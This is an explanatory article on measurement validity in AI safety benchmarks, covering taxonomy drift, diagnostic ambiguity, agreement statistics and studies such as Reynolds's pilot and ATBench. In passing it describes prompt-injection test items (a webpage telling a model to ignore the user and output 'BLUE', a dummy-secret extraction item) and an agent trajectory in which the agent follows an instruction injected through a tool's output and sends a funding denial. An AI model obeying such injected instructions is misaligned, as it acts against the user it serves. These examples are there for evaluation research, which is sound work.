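# Taxonomy drift and diagnostic ambiguity in AI safety benchmarks: measuring whether categories keep their meaning

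## What a safety benchmark's label records

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring procedure that developers and researchers use to estimate how often an AI model behaves in ways they consider harmful. Most benchmarks test language models. They sort items or responses into categories such as "privacy", "fraud", "refusal" or "policy violation", and report a number for each. People then draw conclusions from the category names, so a model with 5% violations under "privacy" looks safer with personal data than one with 20%.

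That comparison is valid only if "privacy" meant the same thing both times. A category's name can stay the same even when the wording of the items, the material around them, the model, or the person or program that grades the answers changes. Category instability is any resulting change in a category's labels or in its relations to other measures. One kind is taxonomy drift, in which a revised set of categories moves unchanged responses from one category to another.

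### One item, from category to score

In an invented example, a benchmark's designers want to cover privacy, so they write a prompt in which a user pastes in a gardening club's membership list and asks for Maria's phone number in order to return a watering can.

The designers began with a broad idea. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) calls the loose set of meanings around such an idea the background concept, and the explicit definition that a team draws from it the systematized concept. One team might define a privacy violation as any disclosure of a personal detail, while another might count only disclosures that the person concerned would not expect. People who put their phone numbers on a club list presumably expect calls about watering cans, so the first team would treat a helpful answer that gives out a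 number for that purpose as a violation and the second would not, though both would label their results "privacy".

The label also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and this prompt has many close variants. Without the watering can, the request looks more like an attempt to track somebody down, and a model may refuse it even though the user wants the same information.

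The evaluator usually puts the prompt in a wrapper before the model sees it. The wrapper may include a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever operates the model), an answer format, a document, or the software through which the model uses tools. Giving out the number is the model's job if the system prompt introduces it as the club secretary's assistant, but breaks an instruction if the system prompt forbids the release of personal data. If the answer format permits only "yes" or "no", the model cannot give out the number.

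The model then generates a response, usually with some randomness, so one run may produce the phone number and the next a suggestion to ask the club secretary. A third may produce "it's in the fourth row of your list", which doesn't contain the number but still gives the user everything they wanted.

The grader, which may be a rule, a person or a language model, assigns a label to each of these answers. A rule that searches the text for a phone number catches the first answer and misses the third. A person would probably treat the two alike. An LLM judge, a language model used as the grader, might do either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs to such a judge: the material to evaluate, a criterion, an instruction to score items singly or against each other, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score or label and can add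 an explanation. Changing any of the inputs can change the label.

Suppose every grader agrees that the model gave out a phone number. The label still depends on the codebook, the written rules for assigning labels. The first version counts any release of contact details as a violation, so the response is labeled "privacy violation". A second version adds the exception "unless the user already holds the information". Because the user had pasted in a list containing the number, the same response is now labeled "no violation".

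Finally, the evaluator adds up the labels. Suppose a category has 20 items, and the grader marks four as violations and leaves four unresolved. The violation rate is 20% (4 of 20) if the evaluator counts the unresolved items as harmless, and 25% (4 of 16) if the evaluator drops them. Wallach and colleagues therefore count aggregation procedures as measuring instruments, along with annotation guidelines and scoring rules.

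*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes this chain as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety, and outputs and scores stand in for behaviour under those prompts. The review recommends that evaluators record system prompts, judge versions and scoring rubrics word for word. Without that record, a later reader who finds a different privacy score cannot tell which part of the chain changed.

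### Construct, reliability and validity

A score's construct is the attribute it should measure. For the gardening-club item, the construct might be the model's tendency to release personal information to people with no right to it. Nobody can observe a tendency directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that researchers have to infer constructs from things they can observe, and that each inference involves assumptions. Psychologists have long faced this problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs construct validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of something without an operational definition.

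Jacobs and Wallach start with an easier quantity, a person's height. They write the n-th reading from a ruler as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. But if the ruler's first centimetre has been sawn off, every reading is a centimetre too high, and averaging more readings doesn't remove the error. Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, link reliability to random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them all the same way.

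A perfectly repeatable label can still measure the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which an undesirable response is defined as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Any two graders could apply that rule without disagreeing, and the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. In the paper's notation, s(R; P) is the criterion that would truly settle whether response R to prompt P is undesirable, and J(R; P) is the verdict of the judge that evaluators have. Evaluators compute their rates from J but want conclusions about s, and agreement between two copies of J gives no information about how far J is from s. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses the phrase "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing" to describe the result when a panel agrees perfectly about distorted material.

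The mistake can be less absurd than in the hibiscus example. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began with the claim. Somebody paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The addition was correct and would have given the same total on every run.

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. By this definition, validity depends on the claim as well as the test. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes the same view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validation applies to the inference people draw from a score. The gardening-club labels might support the claim that a model repeats contact details on request without supporting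 the claim that a hospital can trust it with patient records.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, two of which matter especially for categories that share a name. Convergent validity is how closely a score agrees with scores from already validated instruments for the same or a similar construct. Discriminant validity is how much it differs from scores for dissimilar constructs. A "privacy" score that only tracked a model's general readiness to refuse would have poor discriminant validity.

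### Flips, agreement and rank

The simplest measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of items whose label changes between two conditions. If graders label 100 responses under an old and a new codebook and 12 labels differ, the flip rate is 12%. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. If 5 labels change when the graders repeat the old procedure, the excess flip rate is 12% minus 5%, or 7 percentage points.

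A category's violation rate can stay the same even when individual labels flip. If six of the 12 flips go from "no violation" to "violation" and six go the other way, the rate does not change. If nine go one way and three the other, it changes by six points. McNemar's test, one of the methods that Chandrahas (2026) implements in *evalci* for comparing paired results, uses only the items whose labels flipped (the discordant pairs) to test whether flips in one direction are more likely than in the other. A split of nine to three leaves this uncertain, because if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

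The percentage of labels on which two graders agree is misleading when one label is common. In the following invented table, a human grader marks 10 of 100 responses as violations, and two LLM judges label the same responses.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Human and judge both mark "violation" | 0 | 5 |
| Only the human marks "violation" | 10 | 5 |
| Only the judge marks "violation" | 0 | 5 |
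| Neither marks "violation" | 90 | 85 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Judge A labels every response "no violation". It finds none of the violations, but it agrees with the human on 90% of the responses because the human gave 90% of them that label. This is the majority-label baseline, the agreement a judge gets by always giving the most common label. Judge B finds half of the violations, but its percentage agreement is no higher.

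Cohen's kappa separates the two by correcting for chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader used the same proportions of labels but assigned them independently of the other grader. Complete agreement gives κ = 1. Judge B and the human each mark 10% as violations, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. For Judge A, pₑ is 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so κ = 0.

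Kappa can be low for rare labels even when graders agree on almost every response. Suppose two graders label 100 responses. They agree on one violation and 95 harmless responses, and each marks two violations that the other does not. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.31. Two graders who each labeled half the responses as violations and agreed on 80% would get 0.60. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "Kappa paradox" and warn against comparing kappa values across studies. The same caution applies to comparing safety categories with different violation rates. Kappa is much easier to interpret alongside the full table of both graders' labels.

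Cohen's kappa also assumes that the same two graders label every item. Caban suggests Fleiss' kappa when the graders change between items but their number stays the same, and Krippendorff's alpha when ratings are missing or the number of graders varies. Both also correct for chance agreement. Caban adds that the usual verbal scale, on which a kappa above 0.61 is "substantial", comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority for AI evaluation.

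Rank correlation compares the order in which two measures place a set of models. Suppose one codebook ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on privacy, and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is each model's change of rank and n is the number of models. Here the squared changes sum to 4, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of models. Eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two reverse it, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. (Both formulas assume no ties.) Spearman's coefficient gives more weight to large changes of rank. If the first model drops to last and the others each move up a place, Spearman's is 0 and Kendall's is 0.2. Neither coefficient detects a change that affects all models alike. If a stricter codebook doubled every model's violation rate, both would be 1.

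### Counting items, not rows

A flip rate from 100 items is an estimate, since another 100 items from the same larger set would give a somewhat different rate. The bootstrap estimates how much the rate would vary between such samples. The analyst draws 100 items at random from the original 100, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the flip rate and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates form the bootstrap interval. For 12 flips in 100 items, the interval runs from roughly 6% to 19%.

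Suppose the evaluator asks for Maria's number in ten different wordings, and does the same for each of the other 99 items. The results table has 1,000 rows, but the ten about Maria share the same club list and watering can, so if the new codebook flips one of them, it will probably flip the rest. In the extreme case where the ten rows for each item always flip together, the table contains only 100 independent observations. Resampling single rows would then give an interval of about 10% to 14%, when the correct interval is still 6% to 19%.

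The remedy is to resample whole items with all their rows, which Chandrahas's software does for any grouping the user specifies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses a clustered standard error for the same purpose. This formula adds a term to the usual variance for the correlation between rows in the same group. The term is zero if the rows within a group are uncorrelated, and if they are identical, each group counts as one observation. A group may also be larger than an item. If twenty items reuse one club list with a different name in each request, it is safer to group by list.

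Miller's analysis also shows that if a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is (V + W/K) / n, where V is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. A larger K reduces only the W/K term, so collecting more answers about Maria's phone number can't make up for having too few items about privacy.

### Which evidence answers which question

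Each way of studying category instability fixes some links of the chain and lets others vary, which limits what researchers can learn from it. For example, when researchers relabel stored responses, the model cannot be the cause of a changed label, because it has not run again. The last row of the table includes tests of measurement invariance and differential item functioning, which check whether models that are equal on the construct get the same results.

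| Design | What researchers do | The question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | Compare definitions and codebooks, without running a model | Do categories with the same name have the same definition? |
| Relabelling of fixed responses | Keep prompts and responses, and change the graders or the codebook | Does the same response keep its label? |
| Controlled experiment | Change one link, such as the item's wording, the wrapper or the grader's instructions, and keep the rest | Does that one change alter the label? |
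| Monitoring of graders | Give an anchor set, a fixed set of responses, to successive versions of a grader | Does the grader still label as it did before? |
| Statistical comparison across benchmarks and models | Analyse scores and item results from many models together | Do scores under one name behave like measures of one construct? |

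## Definitions: taxonomy drift, diagnostic ambiguity and the changes they exclude

The gardening-club response lost its "privacy violation" label because the codebook gained an exception, while the model's answer stayed the same. Someone who saw only the two privacy scores could just as easily conclude that the model had become more careful. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Brett Reynolds, 2026) proposes definitions that distinguish these two explanations. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects what people do with words. Reynolds's test items check, for example, whether a model can tell an instruction from a quotation of one.

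### Four claims behind one label

Reynolds argues that a single pass/fail label can conceal four separate claims.

| Claim | What it concerns | In the gardening-club example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Which action the rules in force allow | The secretary's assistant may give Maria's number to a member |
| Behaviour | What a model does in a stated set of configurations | This model gives out the number under this system prompt |
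| Measurement | Whether a scoring procedure tracks the criterion | The LLM judge treats "it's in the fourth row" as giving out the number |
| Taxonomy | Whether the categories and the rules for assigning them hold for further cases | Responses like this one belong under "privacy", and so will similar responses to new items |

Each claim can fail while the others hold. If the club bans members from sharing numbers, the reference claim fails and old scores can no longer be compared with new ones, even though the model and the judge work as before. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to state each claim in advance, along with the evidence for it, its tolerance for error and the result that would count against it. He has withdrawn an earlier plan to settle such claims with fixed pass/fail thresholds. Good results on one claim don't make up for the failure of another, and a narrower version of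 a failed claim is a new claim that needs its own test.

All four claims reach beyond the cases that evaluators have looked at. Reynolds calls this projectibility, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that concerns what an observation entitles people to predict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* explains, only some concepts can support good inferences beyond the evidence. Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if people observe it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before the date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two statements predict different colours for emeralds that people first examine afterwards. Goodman argued that people rely on "green" because they have long used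 the word to make successful predictions.

A safety category can become rather like "grue". Suppose graders use one codebook until the end of June and a revised one from July, and the benchmark reports both sets of results as "privacy violations". The category then covers responses that violate the first codebook if graded before July and the revised one if graded later. June's violation rate is a poor guide to July's, even for an unchanged model. Most safety categories are also too new to have been used in many successful predictions.

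### The strict definition

Reynolds defines taxonomy drift as the proportion of fixed prompt-response pairs whose category changes under a revision of the taxonomy or codebook that "purports to preserve the construct". If pair i has category aᵢ under the old codebook and bᵢ under the new one, drift is the number of pairs for which aᵢ ≠ bᵢ, divided by the total number of pairs, N. The same graders should apply both codebooks, because differences between graders could also change the categories.

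The definition excludes label changes that follow from a new response. Suppose an evaluator removes the watering can from the request for Maria's number, and the model then refuses. The label changes from "violation" to "no violation", and both labels are correct. A different system prompt or a newer model can have the same effect. Reynolds classifies such changes as behavioural or contextual instability and treats them as a reason to validate the benchmark again. If they counted as drift, upgrading the model could produce drift even if the codebook stayed the same.

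The exclusion also limits what a finding of zero drift shows. A revised codebook might leave every label unchanged on a stored set of chat responses and still give graders no workable rule for a transcript in which an agent looks up a phone number and sends it to someone.

Other researchers use "drift" more broadly. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, a procedure that derives a set of codes from records of what AI systems did. One of its repairs is to relabel codes "whose boundaries have drifted", and users can repeat the repairs on recent records whenever the system changes. This is a sensible way to keep the codes useful, but it can't show why a category's count changed, because the recent records contain new behaviour and the repairs introduce new codes. Even Reynolds lists "codebook drift" among coding errors in his adjudication procedure, where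 it presumably means that graders have gradually departed from the written rules, rather than that the rules were deliberately revised.

Splitting a category inflates the drift count if every new label counts as a change. When a revision divides "privacy" into "contact details" and "health records", every privacy response gets a new label, so drift within the category is 100%. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for standardised records of AI risks, handles splits by numbering each version of the categories and recording which earlier category the data belonged to. Analysts can then count old and new records together under the original name. Only responses that move to a different original category count as changed, so a clean split causes no drift. This preserves the trend in "privacy", but the two new categories still need their own evidence because Reynolds treats a split category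 as a new claim.

### Who decides that a revision preserves the construct?

Checking whether the labels changed is a circular way to decide whether a revision preserved the construct. Every revision that changed labels would count as a change of construct and fall outside the definition of drift, so drift would always be zero.

Read literally, "purports" avoids the circularity because it refers to what the revisers claim. An edit qualifies if their change log describes it as a clarification, and the amount of drift is evidence about whether that description was right. But a team that dislikes the result can say afterwards that it had meant to change the construct, so teams need to record their claim before anyone relabels the responses.

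Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a way to check whether a codebook edit clarifies a category or changes it. They study language models that annotate political texts. When a model's label differs from the reference label, a reviewer reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the relevant codebook entries. The edit is a clarification if the written guidance is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory and the reviewer can repair it using the existing rules. If the repair would need a criterion that the existing definition does not determine, it would extend or alter what the category measures, and Tai and Li leave it to experts in the subject. They revise an entry only when the same fault recurs in most of the reviewed cases. They choose the wording on one sample of documents and evaluate it on another, keeping the model and its settings unchanged.

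One of their codebooks classifies reports of political violence in Pakistan. Its definition of assassination requires deliberate targeting, but the codebook also had a note to use the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds" or other marks of violence. Tai and Li amended the note to require that the report indicate somebody had singled the victim out. They could justify this from the existing definition without knowing how many labels would change, so the reasoning isn't circular.

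Whether an edit causes taxonomy drift or changes the construct depends on how people read the definition. With the gardening-club codebook, some reviewers would say that nobody can "release" a number to a person who already has it on a list, so the new exception is a clarification. Others would say that the exception adds a criterion. The first group would count the same moved labels as taxonomy drift, and the second would count them as a change of construct. A team can limit this problem by asking several reviewers to classify each edit before they see any relabelled responses, and by reporting how often the reviewers agree.

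A written definition may also omit part of what the original graders understood by it. Tai and Li discuss a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only describes. Its developer, Tom Hunter, reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and refinement, whereas independent coders who applied the released codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that some boundaries depended on conventions that the trained coders shared but the released text lacks. The two figures come from different coders in different studies, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. If the original team added one of these conventions to the codebook, they would consider it a clarification, although it would be a new rule to anyone who had only read the released text.

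Even a legitimate clarification is meant to change some labels. Tai and Li measured its effect with F1, which combines the share of a category's members that the model finds with the share of the model's assignments to that category that are correct. After they revised the entries for "other" and "assassination", F1 on new documents rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for "riot", whose entry they had not edited. These figures measure agreement with reference labels, not drift rates, but they show that editing one category can affect its neighbours. Drift is therefore best understood as the share of old labels that depended on the revised wording. Some of those old labels may have been wrong.

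The amount of drift also depends on the grader. Tai and Li based one edit on the errors of Google's Gemma model. The edit raised Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing by 0.044 but lowered that of Meta's Llama model by 0.029. A team that measures a revision's drift with one LLM judge cannot assume it would get the same result with another.

### Sorting out disagreements

Measuring taxonomy drift requires comparing labels assigned under two codebooks. Diagnostic ambiguity can arise under a single codebook when graders disagree about a response and adjudication does not settle it.

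In Reynolds's procedure, evaluators first label each response separately on every criterion, without being asked to reach a consensus. An adjudicator then assigns each disagreement to one of four sources, which might look like this in the gardening-club example.

- **Coding or protocol error.** One grader was still using the old codebook, so the adjudicator corrects the label.
- **Information or context.** One grader saw only the answer "it's in the fourth row", while the other also saw the membership list. The adjudicator gives both graders the same material.
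- **A defect in the item.** The list contains two people called Maria, and the request does not identify which one the user means. The designers need to repair the item.
- **Conflict or instability in the construct.** The list carries the note "for club business only", and the codebook forbids unauthorised disclosure without explaining whether returning a watering can is club business. The graders have read everything correctly and still disagree.

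Reynolds is cautious about attributing inconsistent labels to the category itself. If clarifying the code, the context or the applicable criterion resolves a disagreement, the disagreement belongs under one of the first three headings. If a paraphrase changes the label but not the feature under test, evaluators check whether the item is sensitive to its wording before concluding that the category is unstable.

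An item is diagnostically ambiguous if this process does not settle its label. In the last of the four cases, the adjudicator can identify the exact words in the codebook that cause the disagreement and still have no good reason to choose either label. Reynolds keeps such items in the dataset and reports them as unresolved, because discarding them would make the category look better defined than it is.

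*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies the closely related problem of items with more than one correct rating. Evaluators usually combine several human ratings of such an item into one "gold" label, then choose the LLM judge that agrees best with the gold labels. The judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. Rating indeterminacy is a property of the item and the criterion, whereas diagnostic ambiguity is the outcome of a procedure. An item with two defensible ratings can therefore go unnoticed in adjudication if all the graders happen to choose the same one.

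### An illustration with 200 responses

In an invented example, a team has 200 stored responses, one per item, and its graders have marked 40 of them as privacy violations. The team adds a note to the codebook, records it as a clarification, and asks the same graders to label the responses again. Eighteen labels change, all from "privacy violation" to "no violation". Adjudication leaves the labels of 12 other responses unresolved.

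| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy drift, all responses | 18 / 200 | 9% |
| Drift within the original privacy category | 18 / 40 | 45% |
| Diagnostic ambiguity | 12 / 200 | 6% |

The overall drift rate is only 9%, but the privacy category has lost almost half of its members. The violation rate falls from 20% (40 of 200) to 11% (22 of 200) even though no model was rerun. Drift within each category is therefore at least as important to report as the overall rate, though its estimate is less precise because it uses fewer responses. The 95% interval is roughly 5% to 13% for the overall rate and 30% to 60% for the privacy category.

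To get a noise baseline, the graders code all 200 responses a second time under the old codebook. Suppose six labels change, including two of the 40 privacy violations. The baseline is then 3% overall and 5% within the category, so the excess flip rate is 6 percentage points overall and 40 within it. All 18 changes between the codebooks also go the same way. By the reasoning behind McNemar's test, the chance of this would be about 1 in 131,000 if the codebook made no difference.

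The baseline matters especially when a language model does the grading. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, sampling each rating ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. Those judges used scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, which leave more room for small differences than a choice between "violation" and "no violation". Still, a judge half as inconsistent could produce 9% drift with no revision.

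A team also needs a consistent rule for counting the 12 unresolved responses. If all 12 had a definite label under the old codebook, the team could count the loss of that label as a change, which would raise drift to 30 of 200, or 15%. If the team leaves them out, drift is 18 of 188, or 9.6%. If the team reports drift and ambiguity separately, with the number of responses behind each, readers can calculate either figure.

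Tai and Li give a rule for choosing the sample size. If a revision changes the labels of a proportion p of a category, a team needs roughly 8/p documents from that category to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. To see why, suppose that the revision changes d of n labels, all in the same direction. The change is d/n and its standard error is about √d/n, so their ratio is √d. An 80% chance of detection requires a ratio of about 2.8, so d has to be about eight. With 40 privacy violations, the team can expect to detect a revision that moves 20% of them but may well miss one that moves 10%. Tai and Li describe this as a favourable case, and a noisy grader would raise the number of documents needed.

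Reynolds's definition also applies to one criterion at a time. Each response has a separate category for each criterion, such as task success (whether the model did what the user asked), policy compliance (whether it followed the rules) and failure attribution (the reason evaluators give for a failure). Suppose the privacy revision changes 18 labels for policy compliance, two for task success and 40 for failure attribution. Drift is then 9%, 1% and 20%. The average of 10% matches none of the three figures, and it would alarm someone who only wanted to know whether the task-success scores were still comparable.

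### The pilot study

Reynolds tried out the labelling system by writing 18 items, giving them to three locally run models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and GLM-4.7-Flash), and labelling the 54 responses himself. The items use harmless stand-ins for dangerous content, such as colour words and dummy secrets. In one, the user asks for a summary of a webpage that contains an instruction to ignore the user and output "BLUE". In its partner item, the instruction comes directly from the user. Reynolds points out that the two items in each of the nine pairs also call for different kinds of answer, so a difference within a pair can't be attributed to the source of the instruction alone.

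He judged 36 responses to be full successes, 11 to be partial successes and seven to be failures. On policy compliance, he marked 46 as compliant, seven as noncompliant and one as ambiguous.

Item AP-SEED-009 gives the model two conflicting instructions about colours and then tells it to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds had specified in advance that the model should ask for clarification or point out the ambiguity. Instead, two of the three models answered "BLUE" and one answered "GREEN". He labeled all three responses as capability failures but later called this the weakest label in the pilot, because picking one of two available readings does not show that a model lacks a capability. The item or the expected answer may be at fault, which puts the reference claim in doubt. Reynolds kept the label because changing it after reading the outputs would mean fitting the standard to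 the answers. He plans to have the item adjudicated by people who have not seen the outputs. The case does not yet count as taxonomy drift or diagnostic ambiguity, because nobody has revised the codebook or completed the adjudication.

In AP-SEED-016, the model should refuse to reveal the dummy secret "ALPHA-000". One model refused but repeated the secret in its explanation. Under a speech-act criterion, it mentioned the string while refusing and did not carry out the request. Under a confidentiality criterion, the secret reached the user. Both descriptions are true, and graders can record both if the codebook has a separate field for each. If it has only a single "violation" field, they have to choose, and they may choose differently. Some apparent ambiguity could therefore come from using one label for two questions. If a later version stated that any appearance of the secret counts as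 disclosure, the compliance label for this response would change, and the revisers would have to justify calling the new rule a clarification.

### What the LLM judges missed

Reynolds also had language models label the 54 responses. The first judge, GLM-4.7-Flash, could see the expected behaviour for each item and graded its own 18 outputs along with the others. It agreed with Reynolds on task success 66.7% of the time, the same rate as a judge that always answered "success". Cohen's kappa was 0.26, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.54 when Reynolds resampled whole items. On four of the six axes, the judge's agreement was statistically indistinguishable from that of a judge that always gives the same label.

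He then repeated the exercise with three judges, each with and without access to the expected behaviour.

| Judge | Expected behaviour | Agreement on task success | Noncompliant responses found (of 7) | Partial successes found (of 11) | Times judge used "partial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Visible | 66.7% | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Withheld | 63.0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | Visible | 64.8% | 5 | 2 | 8 |
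| Mistral 7B | Withheld | 66.7% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Visible | 77.8% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Withheld | 75.9% | 3 | 0 | 1 |

No judge identified more than two of the 11 partial successes. Mistral Small had the highest agreement, but with the expected behaviour visible it never used the label "partial". It matched Reynolds on 42 of the 43 responses that he had marked as full successes or failures. A judge like this would be useless for measuring drift at the boundary between partial and full success, because its labels would stay the same under almost any revision of that boundary. A team could mistake those unchanged labels for evidence that the category is stable.

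Withholding the expected behaviour appeared to make the judges worse, but the evidence is weak. Mistral Small's agreement on policy compliance fell by 16.7 points. Across all three judges, Reynolds found an average drop of 5.2 points, with an interval from −8.5 to 21.6. A simple rule-based check gave high priority to all seven noncompliant responses, more than any of the language models found.

These comparisons take Reynolds's labels as the standard, and he also wrote the items and their expected answers. When he and a judge disagree, the pilot can't show which of them is right. With 18 toy items and three modest models, it also gives no estimate of how often such problems occur in larger safety benchmarks.

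The pilot also did not measure taxonomy drift. Reynolds has defined the metric but has not yet applied a revised codebook to the stored responses. In his next planned study, independent evaluators will label the same 54 responses. They will record failure attribution in four fields instead of the pilot's one: what went wrong, where, why, and how strong the evidence for that explanation is. Any difference between their attributions and his could come from the new codebook or the new graders. To measure drift, the same evaluators would have to label the responses under both versions of the codebook.

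## Relabelling fixed responses: human agreement and changes of taxonomy

When researchers relabel stored responses, they need to change either the annotators or the category scheme, but not both. Having different annotators apply the same scheme shows how far its categories depend on who uses them, while having the same annotators apply a second scheme shows taxonomy drift.

### Three annotators and 50 agent trajectories

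In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) took the first approach with trajectories, which are complete records of an AI agent's exchanges with a user and with software tools. The benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe trajectory has a label for its risk source (where the danger entered, 8 categories), its failure mode (what the agent did wrong, 14 categories) and the resulting harm (10 categories).

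Annotators must choose exactly one category each for risk source, failure mode and harm. The risk source is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the failure mode is the dominant unsafe behaviour, and the harm is the principal consequence. If several categories fit, annotators choose the one most central to the causal chain.

In one trajectory, a user asks an agent to assess a company and send out a funding decision. A tool returns a false fraud alert and an inserted instruction to proceed without verification, and the agent sends a denial. The risk source is clearly corrupted tool feedback. The benchmark labels the failure mode as providing inaccurate or unverified information, but the agent's behaviour also fits another category in the taxonomy, failing to validate a tool's output. Careful readers could disagree about which behaviour was dominant.

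Three graduate students with research experience in agent safety independently labeled 50 of the unsafe trajectories. Li and colleagues then compared the students' labels with the benchmark's final labels.

| Agreement with final labels | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| Annotator 2 | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| Annotator 3 | 86% | 72% | 86% |
| Average | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |

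All three annotators did worst on failure mode. Their 150 failure-mode labels cover only 50 trajectories. The 95% interval around 67% runs from about 60% to 75% if the annotators' successes were independent, and from about 54% to 80% if they always succeeded or failed together. But the same people read the same trajectories for all three questions, so general carelessness would not explain why failure mode was so much lower.

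### What agreement with audited labels leaves out

Software generated each trajectory from a planned set of labels. Five reviewers from the author team then audited all 1,000 trajectories to produce the final labels, with two reviewers for each trajectory and a third to settle disagreements. They changed only five of the safe/unsafe verdicts, but 64 risk-source labels, 67 failure-mode labels and 34 harm labels.

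The audit therefore changed about 13% of the failure-mode labels, whereas the three annotators chose a different label from the final one 33% of the time. The difference in task may explain much of this gap. A reviewer who checks whether the trajectory supports an existing label can accept it even if they would have chosen another. In the funding example, a reviewer would probably have accepted either failure mode. A low correction rate in an audit is therefore weak evidence that independent annotators would choose the same category.

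Agreement with the final labels also doesn't show how often the annotators agreed with each other. Annotators 1 and 2 matched the final failure-mode label on 35 and 30 of the 50 trajectories, so they could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 30% to 90% of them. The figure would be 30% if both matched the final label on only 15 trajectories and exactly one of them matched it on each of the other 35. It would be 90% if both matched it on 30 and chose the same alternative on the 15 that neither matched. In that case, the final labels might be the ones that need rechecking.

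The percentages also do not correct for chance. If all 14 failure modes were equally common, chance agreement would be 7%, and the observed 67.3% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65. If one failure mode accounted for half of the labels and the rest were equally common, chance agreement would be 27% and kappa 0.55. With eight equally common risk sources, kappa for risk source would be 0.82, so the number of categories does not explain why agreement was lower for failure mode. These kappas would measure agreement with the final labels, because calculating kappa between annotators requires their individual choices.

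The best model that Li and colleagues tested identified the final failure mode in only 16.5% of the unsafe trajectories. They attribute part of this low score to ambiguity in the labels, but the gap between it and the human figure of 67% suggests that most of the shortfall is due to the model.

### Merging nine datasets

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, changed the category scheme as well as the annotators. They pooled 32,460 conversations and agent records from nine safety datasets into a benchmark, GuardZoo. They aligned overlapping categories to get 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to get 15.

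Merging categories raises agreement without making graders more accurate. Two graders who would have disagreed about whether a response was hate speech or discrimination now give it the same label. The merged category will also show no drift if the benchmark later changes the boundary between hate speech and discrimination.

Changing the taxonomy may also remove some distinctions. GuardZoo has a category for sensitive information about organizations and governments, but none of its 15 category names refers to the personal data of private individuals. A response that wrongly disclosed Maria's phone number would have to go under a broader category, such as "non-violent unethical behavior".

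Mo and colleagues had three language models from different companies relabel every item under the new scheme, because they expected that translating the old labels would introduce errors. They accepted the result only if all three models agreed on whether the item was safe and on its exact set of categories. This settled 20,133 items. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to human adjudicators.

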